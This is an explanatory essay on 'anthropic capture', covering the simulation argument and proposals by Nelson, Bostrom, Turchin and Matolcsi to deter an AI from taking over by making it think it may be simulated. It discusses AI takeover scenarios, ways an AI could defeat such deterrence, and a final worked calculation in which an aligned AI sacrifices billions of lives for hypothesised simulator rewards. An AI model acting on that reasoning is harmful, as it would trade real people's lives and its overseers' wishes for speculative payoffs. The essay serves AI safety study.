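# Anthropic capture: how beliefs about being simulated could turn a well-meaning superintelligence against human interests

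## The simulation argument and reasoning about which observer you are

Anthropic capture occurs when an AI's behaviour is shaped by its belief that it may be in a simulation whose makers reward or punish it. The idea grew out of the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, and it depends on a disputed part of probability theory about how to reason about which observer you are.

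Suppose a government lets a very capable AI decide how to ration a vaccine in a pandemic. The AI has good data and good intentions. It knows that its developers put it through thousands of simulated choices like this one, using invented patients, and it suspects that a more advanced civilisation could run a simulation that nobody inside could distinguish from reality. If the AI is in such a simulation, the patients may be database entries, with the decision affecting only the people watching from outside. What the AI should do seems to depend on how likely it thinks it is to be in a simulation, and on what is at stake if it is.

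### Bostrom's argument

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world one experiences is a computer simulation run by someone outside it. Base reality is the world that no other world simulates, and the simulators are whoever runs a simulation, real or merely supposed. Bostrom's argument does not assert the simulation hypothesis. Its conclusion, which Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates, is that at least one of these propositions is true:

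1. The human species will very likely go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, roughly a technologically mature civilisation with enormous computing power.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history ("ancestor simulations").
3. We almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

The reasoning behind this is short. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to maturity, $f_I$ the fraction of mature civilisations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and $N$ the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

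$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N}{f_P \, f_I \, N + 1}$$

The product counts the simulated histories per civilisation, and the 1 stands for the single unsimulated history that each civilisation has.

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million. Then $f_P f_I N$ is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so $f_{sim}$ is 100/101, or about 99%. For $f_{sim}$ to be only 1% with the same $N$, $f_P f_I$ would have to be about one in a hundred million. So with $N$ this large, either almost no civilisations survive, almost no survivors are interested, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

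Bostrom bases his case for a large $N$ on estimates of what computers could do in a technologically mature civilisation. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) quotes a calculation from the 2003 paper that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki later amended the formula, which had relied on the unstated assumption that civilisations that never run simulations do not have vastly larger early populations than those that do.

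### From a fraction to a belief

Moving from the fraction of people who are simulated to a belief about oneself takes another step, which Thomas reconstructs with an analogy. If a smoker knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer, and knows little else that is relevant, the smoker should put their own risk at about one in fifteen. By the same reasoning, if 99% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, we should be 99% confident that we do too.

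The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the Bland Indifference Principle, which holds that someone with no information about which of several observers they are should divide their belief evenly among them. The principle concerns self-locating belief, meaning belief about which observer one is, or where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. The FAQ defends the principle by counting correct guesses. If most observers with experiences like ours are simulated, and all of them guess "not simulated", most of them guess wrong.

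*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) denies that a rational agent must follow any such principle. Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A person who wakes without an alarm doesn't know the time, but facts about how long people sleep can determine the odds. The second kind arises in Adam Elga's thought experiment, where Dr Evil gets a credible message that someone has just made an exact duplicate of him, and he can't tell which of the two he is. Adlam argues that no physical process assigned him to one body rather than the other, so there is no fact beyond the physical ones for a probability to describe. In Adlam's view the counting defence doesn't help, because a bet that wins for most of the copies is the right bet only for someone whose goal is that most copies win. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), which is mainly about quantum mechanics, reaches a similar conclusion and extends it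 to the simulation hypothesis.

If Adlam is right, an AI doesn't have to conclude that it is probably simulated, but it wouldn't be making a mistake if it did, since Adlam allows any division of belief among the copies that obeys the probability axioms. That offers little reassurance to someone who has to build the AI. Adlam's scepticism also applies only to the division of belief within a given world. How likely the world is to contain simulations at all is still an ordinary question of evidence.

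### SSA and SIA

Bland indifference does not address whether an observer's own existence is evidence for a world with many observers over a world with few. Two rules lead to different answers.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future, in some chosen class, called the reference class. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* uses this form of SSA. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, in proportion to how many there are.

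A coin toss shows the difference between SSA and SIA. If a fair coin lands heads, someone creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands tails, they create ten people, in Rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look the same from inside, and each person knows the set-up. SSA leaves the chance of heads at one half, because at least one person would exist either way. SIA makes tails ten times as likely as heads. Suppose one person then learns that they are in Room 1. That was certain on heads and had a one in ten chance on tails, so the odds of heads rise tenfold under both rules.

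| Rule | Chance of heads on waking | Chance of heads after reading "Room 1" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSA | 1/2 | 10/11 |
| SIA | 1/11 | 1/2 |

Both rules have critics, and each gives strange results in other cases. For simulations, the choice between them can matter a lot. Suppose one possible world has no simulations, and another is the same except that every ordinary observer has 99 simulated counterparts. If the two worlds start at even odds, they stay there under SSA, and the chance of being simulated is half of 99%, or 49.5%. Under SIA, the second world gets a hundred times the weight of the first, and the chance rises to 98%.

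### Objections to the argument

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, accepts the three alternatives and argues that the second is probably true. Simulated people may run simulations of their own, and every new layer uses computing power from the machines at the bottom. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated therefore has to fear that running simulations will overload those machines, or that someone at a lower level will shut it down to prevent this. Civilisations that have survived to maturity are presumably careful about such risks, so they don't run simulations. Harris considers the objection that humans are hardly careful about climate change or nuclear weapons, and replies that those are failures of collective action, whereas a single civilisation has reason to hold back whatever the others do.

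How much this lowers the probability depends on how close to universal the restraint is. In the worked example, 99% of mature civilisations already ran no simulations, and the fraction of simulated people was still 99%. Bostrom's FAQ partly supports Harris by noting that simulators could halt a simulated civilisation that starts to use too much computing power. Trying to run simulations would then be dangerous only for a simulated civilisation, so a civilisation that thought it had a good chance of being in base reality, and wanted the simulations badly enough, might go ahead.

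Another worry is that the argument may undermine its own evidence. The case for large numbers of simulations rests on evidence about computers from physics and computer science, but if we are in a simulation, we have only ever studied simulated computers. Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, calls this selective scepticism: the argument requires us to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence about what we ourselves are made of. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that anyone who accepts the conclusion can no longer rely on the premise. Schwarz thinks we should give up the principle of indifference, because scenarios in which our ordinary methods of inquiry fail deserve very little belief to begin with.

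Bostrom's reply considers two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, and the original reasoning shows that at least one of the three alternatives is true. The reply successfully defends the conclusion that at least one of the three is true, but it gives much less support to the simulation hypothesis itself. In the second case we are, by assumption, not simulated, so that case cannot add any probability to the third alternative.

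Thomas avoids the problem by assuming for the moment that you are not simulated, so that your evidence about computers is good, and then asking how many simulated people there will be for each real person in a situation like yours. If there is a 1% chance that there will be a million, and otherwise there will be none, the expected ratio is ten thousand to one. Thomas proves that, if indifference holds and the rest of your evidence is irrelevant, the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio. Conversely, someone who refuses to go above even odds must hold that, if we are in base reality, the chance of a million simulated people per real one is at most one in a million. That is a very confident forecast, but many people will find it easier to accept than near-certainty that they are simulated.

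Schwarz argues that most programs capable of generating experiences would generate poor, fragmented and chaotic ones, so a rich and coherent life is some evidence against being simulated. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thomas's paper also points to the billions of years our universe seems to have spent without life, which few simulators would bother to run. The usual answer is that simulators wouldn't need to run those years. Bostrom points out that a simulation has to include only enough to look real to those inside, as a video game draws only what the player can see, and that simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a flaw.

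The strength of this objection depends on how far simulated observers outnumber real ones. Suppose the ratio is 100 to 1, and one simulation in a thousand looks as ordinary as our world does. Among observers of ordinary-looking worlds, there is then one simulated observer for every ten real ones, so the chance of being simulated falls from 99% to about 9%. If the ratio is instead a million to one, the same discount still leaves the chance at about 99.9%.

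### How probable Bostrom thinks it is

People who take the argument seriously mostly put the probability that we are simulated well below 99%, because they spread their belief over all three alternatives. Harris cites estimates of about 20% from Bostrom, in a 2005 piece, and about 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers. Thomas reads the 2003 paper as implying roughly a third. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest false precision. Schwarz is moderately confident that the hypothesis is false.

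Bostrom thinks this has almost no implications for how people should act and that, to a first approximation, we should do what we would do anyway. But he writes in the FAQ that considerations about simulation may affect what a machine superintelligence chooses to do.

### Why an AI may have more reason to suspect a simulation

An AI that is about to gain decisive power over the world could reasonably assign a higher probability to being in a simulation than a human would. Part of the reason is that an AI is easier to simulate. Simulating a person requires reproducing a brain, which no one knows how to do, but an AI is already software. Anyone who has a copy can run it as often as they like, and the simulated world only has to supply the text, images and sensor readings that the AI would receive. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) points out that engineers already use simulations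 to train minds that will later act in the real world. An AI therefore knows that its makers are able and willing to simulate a world for it, at least crudely, while a human has to guess whether anyone will ever be able and willing to simulate creatures like us.

The other part is how much the AI would interest simulators. Bostrom's FAQ asks whether someone like Elon Musk has extra reason to suspect a simulation, and suggests that simulators might favour world-historical figures and simulate everyone else in less detail. The first AI able to take over a planet would be a more notable figure than any human. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* gives a motive: an AI that expects to deal with other AIs may want to learn what they are like, and could replay the events that produced them many times over. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned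 AI into sparing your life*, wants humanity's distant descendants to do this on purpose, and argues that if they did, there would be more young civilisations building powerful AI inside simulations than outside. A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* estimates, with very low confidence, that simulations run for science or trade might make up more than a hundred-thousandth of everything that exists, weighted by how much of reality it takes up, and that perhaps half of those would show the period around the arrival of powerful AI. That share, though small, could still be larger than the share of unsimulated reality that consists of the same brief period.

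If each real AI at that point has a thousand simulated counterparts and can't tell itself from them, then under bland indifference it should assign a probability of 1 in 1,001 to being the real one. Harris's objection mostly doesn't apply here, because it concerns whole simulated histories whose conscious inhabitants go on to build simulations. A simulation of a single scene ends when the AI has made its choice, before anyone in it builds a simulation.

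The argument is weakest in its assumption that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom calls the reasoning about exceptional individuals "murky", and Matolcsi grants that humans with present technology could not fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi's argument depends on far more advanced simulators, and it is aimed at an AI just clever enough to take over, before it has had time to improve itself much. As such an AI spread through space, it should become more confident that it is real, because simulators would have less and less reason to devote resources to so large a world.

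### What an agent does with such a probability

A probability affects a decision only when something is at stake. The standard way to combine probability and stakes is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A treatment that is certain to save five people has an expected value of five lives, while one with a 1% chance of saving a thousand has an expected value of ten. An agent that maximises expected value chooses the second.

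How much something is worth depends on the agent's values. Here, an aligned AI is one whose values the people it serves would endorse. The definition doesn't cover the AI's prior beliefs, whether it follows SSA or SIA, or whether it maximises expected value, so two aligned AIs could want the same things for humanity and still disagree about whether humanity is real.

Values also differ in how they scale with resources. Satiable values can be almost fully satisfied with a modest amount, as when an AI wants only to survive or to finish one large but limited task. Under linear values, twice the resources, or twice the good lives, are always worth twice as much. Matolcsi's example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but a utilitarian who wants as many happy people as possible also has linear values.

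Suppose both kinds of agent can choose either one planet for certain or a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of winning a million planets and otherwise nothing. The linear agent takes the gamble, because it values it at a thousand planets. If one planet already gives the satiable agent 99% of everything it could want, the sure planet is worth 0.99 to it and the gamble at most 0.001, so it takes the planet.

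Human values can be mixed. Matolcsi gives weight to the ordinary wish for friends and their children to live, which one planet can satisfy, but also has sympathy for the view that value grows in proportion to resources. An AI that faithfully adopted such a person's values would adopt both.

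## Anthropic capture as a way to control an AI

The first people to write about anthropic capture saw it as a possible defence against an AI with bad goals.

### Nelson's promise

In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a proposal to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Nelson imagined two versions of the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson asked whether people in 2007 could deter the rogue AI even if nothing they did could affect which version happens.

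Nelson's answer was a loud public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, Nelson will ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same goals and observations. The friendly AI will run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy decides to do so, Nelson will shut it down before its calculation finishes. If it rewrites its own code to become friendly, it may finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 will have read the promise on the internet and won't be able to tell whether it is the original or the copy. Nelson thought this had a low but non-zero probability of working. In a second version, Nelson promised to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then to act as though that had been the original promise.

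Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil and his duplicate has the same structure. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), an entry on Nelson's blog, notes that Elga thought a rational Dr Evil should let himself be deterred by what might happen to the duplicate, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not give in. Elsewhere on the blog, Nelson admits that no human would accept this kind of argument, so the proposal depends on an AI taking it more seriously than people do.

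The approach also depends on the AI believing the promise. Turchin (2021) points out in *Message to Any Future AI* that the rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will ever have a friendly AI to ask, or that a friendly AI could reproduce the rogue one. Turchin addresses future AIs directly and asks any friendly AI in the universe to simulate enormous numbers of plausible rogue AIs. The rogue AI then can't dismiss the argument just by concluding that humans on Earth were bound to fail at building a friendly AI.

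### Bostrom's Box 8

Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a boxed passage on pages 134 and 135 of a chapter on capability control, which means limiting what an AI can do, whatever it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists anthropic capture as a separate method, alongside boxing (restricting the AI's contact with the world), stunting (restricting its abilities or information) and tripwires (shutting it down if it crosses some line). In the book, it comes at the end of the discussion of incentive methods, which try to make cooperation serve the AI's own goals. Bostrom introduces it as an esoteric consideration that might make such methods more workable than they first appear.

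Incentive methods have weaknesses that anthropic capture could reduce. In Bostrom's main example, the AI wants "cryptographic reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its operators hand out at a steady rate and can quickly destroy. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on, so it has little reason to gamble on a distant future. If defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries less than 1%, the AI always cooperates. But it might reasonably worry that the humans will change their minds or be unable to deliver the tokens, and a sufficiently powerful AI could seize the whole reward system. Seizing rewards from simulators would be much harder, since they control the hardware that the AI runs on.

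In Box 8, Bostrom suggests that an early-stage superintelligence may give substantial probability to being in a simulation, because it would take little computing power to simulate. How this affects its behaviour depends on its goals. An AI with linear values, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible, might act much as if it were certain that it was in base reality, even if it thought this fairly unlikely, because it could make far more paperclips there. Bostrom argues in a note that base reality presumably has more resources, since every computation in a simulation also takes place on the computer running it. He concedes that this isn't a strict proof, because universes that contain simulations might have so many more resources than other universes that simulated civilisations have more on average than unsimulated ones.

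If an AI has satiable values, such as wanting a few reward tokens or forty-five virtual paperclips, a simulation can satisfy it as well as base reality can. Suppose it also believes that in most simulated worlds matching its observations, it will get its reward if it cooperates but not if it escapes or acts against its creators' interests. Bostrom writes that it may then cooperate, even if it could take over the world and would achieve more by doing so. He suggests that a prohibition backed by a simulator who doesn't exist might restrain such an AI better than a thick steel door. According to a further note, nobody has fully worked out the implications of such considerations, and more ordinary AI safety problems probably have to come first.

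### When compliance pays

The argument can be put as an inequality. Let $p$ be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose simulators reward good behaviour. Let $r$ be what it gains by behaving well if that is true, and $c$ what it loses by behaving well if its world is real, both measured in whatever the AI values. An AI that maximises expected value complies when

$$p\,r > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

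In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi describes a deal in which an AI that spares Earth gives up one planet if its world is real and receives ten if it is simulated. So $c$ is 1, $r$ is 10, and the AI does better by complying when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. If $p$ is 20%, for instance, the AI expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8.

Matolcsi's example of an AI that would accept is a paperclip maximiser, the kind of AI that Bostrom expected to ignore simulations. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser expects to get only what it can make inside the simulation, so $r$ is tiny, whereas Matolcsi's simulators let the AI out and give it planets in their own universe. Their offer also answers Donald Hobson's objection to Turchin that an AI which values only what it does in the real world will ignore the possibility that it is simulated. Turchin replied that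 other AIs might be observing it in the real world, or that its makers might release it there only if it passed a simulated test.

Satiable values lower the threshold in two ways. The AI loses little by giving up a planet it hardly needs, so $c$ is small. If defiance gets it switched off in a simulation, it loses nearly everything it cares about, so $r$ is large. In a draft on Nelson's blog, an AI scores 1 if it takes over the real world with no regard for anyone, 0.999 if it takes over but grudgingly looks after people, and 0 if simulators cut off its reward. Here $c$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 0.999, so the AI should look after people once $p$ is above one in a thousand.

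| AI and terms | Loss if real ($c$) | Gain if simulated ($r$) | Complies when $p$ is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, simulators offer nothing outside | 1 planet | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| Linear, simulators offer ten planets | 1 planet | 10 planets | 9.1% |
| Linear, simulators offer a thousand planets | 1 planet | 1,000 planets | 0.1% |
| Satiable, Nelson's numbers | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

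Nobody knows how high $p$ would be. Turchin gives three estimates, intended as minimums: a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is about how it treats its creators. Their product is 0.5%, which is five times what Nelson's AI needs but far below Matolcsi's 9%. To persuade a linear AI at those odds, simulators would have to offer it more than 199 planets for each one it gave up.

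*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010), which Bostrom cites on how an AI's values affect its response, applies similar reasoning to an AI's dealings with humans. Whether an AI turns on humans depends on whether it expects more value from attacking, given that the attack might fail, than from cooperating. Shulman suggests that if nobody can build a robustly safe AI, people could still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning a fight.

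### Matolcsi's scheme

Matolcsi gives the most detailed account of who might run these simulations and what they would ask for. In this scenario, humanity eventually builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe. Humanity then uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. If computer simulations are not convincing enough, it can let life evolve on real planets surrounded by fake stars and watch from a distance.

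In each simulation where an unaligned AI takes over, the simulators watch what it does next. They want it to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as needed to stop them from destroying themselves. If it does this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

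The simulators reward the AI only if it makes a lasting change to its own goals, so that it won't harm humans, while it still can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it could find out first, it would be kind to simulated humans for the reward and do what it liked to real ones. Before making the change, it must therefore not build much smarter successors, begin colonising space on a large scale, or run experiments designed to strain the simulators' computers. Afterwards it may go on to conquer the rest of the universe and become ever more confident that its world is real, but it will no longer be willing to harm the people on Earth. Changing its goals in this way may be difficult, since it is a version of the alignment problem itself, and Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needs.

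The terms are negotiable. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two for permanently leaving some humans alive and free. It could earn ten more for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants didn't object to. An AI that cared only about its own survival might agree to much more, such as handing power to a new AI aligned with humanity, in return for guaranteed survival. If it only left humans alone, it would get a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Suppose handing over power in the real world carried a 1% risk that the new AI would fail to protect the old one. By the inequality, handing over power would be better for the AI than leaving humans alone once $p$ was above about 2%, since it adds 50 percentage points to the AI's chance of survival in a simulation and subtracts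 one in reality.

Ten planets may be far too little for an AI trying to expand quickly. Leaving Earth habitable could slow its early industry, and Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Each year's loss is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if rival aliens are expanding too. Matolcsi thinks future humans would be willing to give the AI more than that.

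Matolcsi also lists ways the plan could fail. An AI racing to take over before anyone can stop it might use weapons of mass destruction, because losing a few planets would matter far less to it than being first. Its goals might be so repugnant that no decent simulator could give it ten planets to pursue them on. It might refuse to trade a planet it can see for a reward from unseen beings. An AI that found its existence a constant misery might be able to work out that it was real, since Matolcsi wants the simulators never to create a being that will not end up glad to exist. Simulators with scruples would refuse to simulate some situations, and an AI in one of those situations would have nothing to fear from them.

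### Soares's objections

Much of Matolcsi's post replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that clever simulation arguments won't save us. Some of Soares's objections apply only to weaker schemes than Matolcsi's. One is that humans can't fool a superintelligence with present technology, but Matolcsi's simulators are a civilisation spread across galaxies, and the AI can't be sure what kind of computers exist outside its world. Soares also objects that humans can't get half the universe from an AI by offering it less than half, or run the simulations with resources the AI has handed over. Matolcsi asks for a single planet, and the resources come from worlds where humans kept control.

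Soares also sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi replies that the AI would consider who is likely to want to simulate Earth at this moment, and that the descendants of people like us are an obvious answer. The post is meant as evidence for this, because if some humans in 2024 sincerely wanted to run such simulations, people in more successful civilisations probably did too.

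That still leaves the question of how many successful civilisations there are. Suppose a fraction $s$ of civilisations like ours end up with an aligned AI, and each of those runs $n$ simulations. In the rest, an unaligned AI takes over for real. If an AI can't tell which kind of takeover it is part of, the odds that it is simulated are $sn$ to $1-s$, and the condition for compliance becomes

$$n\,r > c\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

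The left side is the total each successful civilisation gives up, apart from the resources used to run the simulations. If one civilisation in five succeeds, each successful one has to give up more than four planets for every planet saved in a typical failed world. If one in a hundred succeeds, it has to give up more than 99. A civilisation that owns galaxies can spare that many.

Soares thinks that $s$ could be unimaginably small. A 20% chance of success may reflect our uncertainty rather than the share of possible futures that go well. The outcome may already be settled, so that it is the same in almost every branch of the quantum "many worlds" starting from today. If humanity were 75 lucky coin flips away from success, $s$ would be $2^{-75}$, and the survivors would have to give up about 40 sextillion planets for each one saved. Soares thinks that even by offering everything they had,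 the survivors would struggle to secure one star for humans in the branches where humanity failed.

Matolcsi counts all civilisations similar enough to ours that they might have had the same idea, including ones that diverged two hundred years ago, and sees no reason to count only branches that split off today. This seems right, because an AI that can't tell its world from a simulation run by one of these more distant civilisations has to take that civilisation into account. But the argument then depends on how common competent civilisations are across a very wide range of histories, which nobody knows.

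In the comments under the post, Soares made a stronger version of this argument. The simulators don't know which AIs arise in worlds like ours, so their guesses will cover a vastly larger range of AIs than physics produces. Any particular real AI would then appear in almost none of their simulations, and it should be almost certain that it is real. Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which AIs physics produces either. Each odd fact about its world, such as its creator's name, is equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, so it isn't evidence for either. If half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, a young AI should put the chance that it is simulated at two-thirds and not change that estimate when it learns such facts.

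Soares and Matolcsi could not agree, and they discussed a $100 bet with judges. They differ on how a mind should reason about something it could work out in principle but lacks the computing power to calculate. With unlimited computing power, the AI could calculate which histories physics makes likely, and Soares would have the better case. A young AI on one planet can't do that, and Soares acknowledged that there is no accepted theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about it. Matolcsi's answer seems more natural for an AI that can't tell the difference, but nobody can guarantee that an unaligned AI would see it that way.

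Soares's last objection is that the winners may prefer to use their planets for something else. They give up ten planets to save one, and Soares guesses that one big universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones. Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad trade for a utilitarian with linear values. But many people would happily give up a tiny share of vast resources to save their friends' children in another world, and a few of them could do so without the others' agreement if they controlled their own resources.

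Commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that people would still feel this way after a million safe years. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all its future wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost a hundred-millionth of their wealth. A separate comment argued that a young AI, unable to tell whether people would keep the promise, would put the chance at one half and still take the deal. At those odds, people would only need to promise twice as much. Nelson had come to see the same weakness. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a later entry on Nelson's blog, warns of a "credibility gap" in which people endorse the plan now but later ignore it or carry it out in some trivial way.

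### Refusing to listen

In 2010 a critic of Nelson's proposal argued that a rogue AI could defeat it by modifying itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind. Anyone who later simulated the AI would find that it had already done this, and would have no reason to carry out a threat that couldn't influence it. A reply at the time pointed out that this defeats the whole approach only if every AI makes itself unable to understand any threat, including threats from people it considers irrational, and if every deterrent simulation counts as a threat.

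Nelson's simulators switch off an AI that misbehaves, and Turchin explicitly asks them to punish it, so both proposals are open to the objection. Matolcsi tries to avoid it by making an offer instead. The AI should be better off for having been simulated whatever it does, so even an uncooperative one may get a server to run on. An AI that committed to ignoring such an offer would give up ten planets. The distinction between an offer and a threat is less clear for an AI that cares only about survival, since it faces a high chance of being switched off if it refuses. Matolcsi replies that without the simulation this AI would never have existed, and so would have had no chance of survival, but an AI might not find this very persuasive.

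An AI that expects to win could also fight back with its own simulations, by planning to simulate many young AIs after its victory and let them all do as they please. If there were enough of them, a young AI would conclude that it was probably in one of those simulations, or in base reality, and had little to gain by sparing anyone. Nelson listed this possibility in 2007, and a commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that the AI would win such a contest because it would control far more resources than the few successful humans. Turchin expects the opposite, because a friendly AI cares enormously about human lives and will devote resources accordingly, while a rogue AI can instead spare humanity by giving up perhaps a millionth of its resources.

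For an AI that maximises expected planets, the contest may not matter much. In the inequality above, only the total number of planets offered counts, so a million simulations that offer ten planets each are worth the same as one that offers ten million. Extra simulations that offer nothing make the AI more confident that it is in one of them, but they don't reduce what it stands to gain from the others. Running many simulations matters more for an AI that acts on whatever situation it thinks most likely. Matolcsi defends running many, arguing that the first AI to take over may not be a perfect maximiser.

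### Training the belief into an AI

All these proposals depend on the AI finding the argument convincing. *A testable framework for AI alignment* instead proposes that developers train the AI from the start to hold the belief, which it calls "Simulation Theology". According to this belief, a "Higher-Level Optimizer" runs the world as a simulation to train humanity for work in base reality. Human lives supply the training data, which is useful only if people are free and live in varied ways. An AI that killed, enslaved or pacified them would ruin the experiment and risk being shut down along with it. The AI couldn't take humanity's place, because the optimizer has no use for AIs. The optimizer also sees everything, so the AI couldn't hide what it did.

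The paper gives ten such elements and defends each by naming the misbehaviour it is supposed to prevent. It does not claim that the story is true. In the inequality, training is meant to push $p$ close to 1, while the threat of destruction keeps $r$ high for any AI that wants to survive.

The evidence for this is an analogy with religion. The paper cites psychological research as evidence that people with psychopathic traits behave much less antisocially if they believe in a God who watches and punishes them. It notes that the effect varies between groups, such as by gender, and urges caution in applying it to machines. It reports no experiments on AI systems but proposes a series of them, starting with fine-tuning existing models on scenarios built around the belief and measuring whether they deceive less, and ending with building the belief into a model's initial training.

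Those experiments could show whether the story makes present models more honest, but it would be harder to show that the belief lasts. The paper concedes that an AI might pretend to believe, and that a superintelligence might reject the story in favour of a simpler one. The second problem seems especially serious because the developers would be asking an AI that weighs evidence better than they do to keep a belief they chose for its effects. The doctrine also encourages the AI to read lucky coincidences in human history as signs of the optimizer's support. An AI that looks for such signs could find others and draw conclusions from them that its developers never intended.

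### Whose wishes the AI follows

Nothing in the inequality requires the simulators to be friendly. If the AI also gives a credence $q$ to simulators who would pay $r'$ for the opposite behaviour, it complies only when

$$p\,r > (1-p-q)\,c + q\,r'$$

If the two kinds of simulator are equally likely and offer equal rewards, their offers cancel out, and any chance that the world is real gives the AI a reason to do what it already wanted to do. If simulators that reward harming people are more likely or offer larger rewards, the AI has a new reason to harm people.

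Matolcsi thinks the AI could work out what its simulators want, despite never having met them, much as it learned to predict which answers human raters would reward. Matolcsi expects successful humans to be the leading candidates, but accepts that an AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it ignores them all, or obeys the likeliest ones whether or not they are friendly to humans. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* lists a similar risk, that other simulation arguments might overwhelm the one Nelson wanted the AI to act on and make its behaviour hard to predict or influence. Anthropic capture protects people only while the AI believes that its simulators want them protected. People's stated wishes matter to a captured AI mainly as a clue to what the simulators will reward.

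## How an AI with good values could be captured

Nelson, Bostrom and Matolcsi wanted to restrain AIs that care about calculations, reward tokens or paperclips. Much the same reasoning could make an aligned AI dangerous. It might sacrifice the interests of the people around it because it believed simulators would do far more good in return.

The argument has five premises:

1. The AI gives a substantial credence, $s$, to being in a simulation.
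2. It thinks it can guess what the simulators want.
3. It thinks they would answer a sacrifice of human interests with a benefit, $B$, that its own values count as good.
4. It maximises expected value.
5. Nothing forbids the sacrifice.

An AI that meets all five conditions will make the sacrifice if $B$ is large enough, even if its makers gave it exactly the values they intended. The five conditions, the formulas and most of the numbers below are reconstructions. The ideas behind them come from several writers, most of whom were asking what humans should do if they might be simulated.

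### A worked example

Suppose the sacrifice would cost $L$ good lives. Let $q$ be the chance that simulators, if there are any, would reward it with $B$ good lives outside the simulation, and let $u$ be the chance that they would give the same reward for refusing. If simulated people count as much as real ones, the AI loses $L$ whether or not its world is real, and it makes the sacrifice when

$$s(q-u)B > L$$

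If the AI thinks that simulated people are not conscious, it counts the loss only in the case where its world is real. The condition becomes

$$s(q-u)B > (1-s)L$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.9, $q-u$ is one in a million, $L$ is 8 billion lives (roughly everyone alive), and $B$ is $10^{20}$ good lives. That reward is small by the standards of this literature. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) uses Bostrom's estimate that the far future of a civilisation from Earth might involve about $10^{52}$ people.

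| Case | Expected gain (lives) | Expected loss (lives) | Sacrifice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people count fully | 90 trillion | 8 billion | Yes |
| Simulated people are not conscious | 90 trillion | 800 million | Yes |
| Simulators are equally likely to reward either choice ($q=u$) | 0 | 8 billion | No |
| The AI values no reward above a trillion lives | 900,000 | 8 billion | No |

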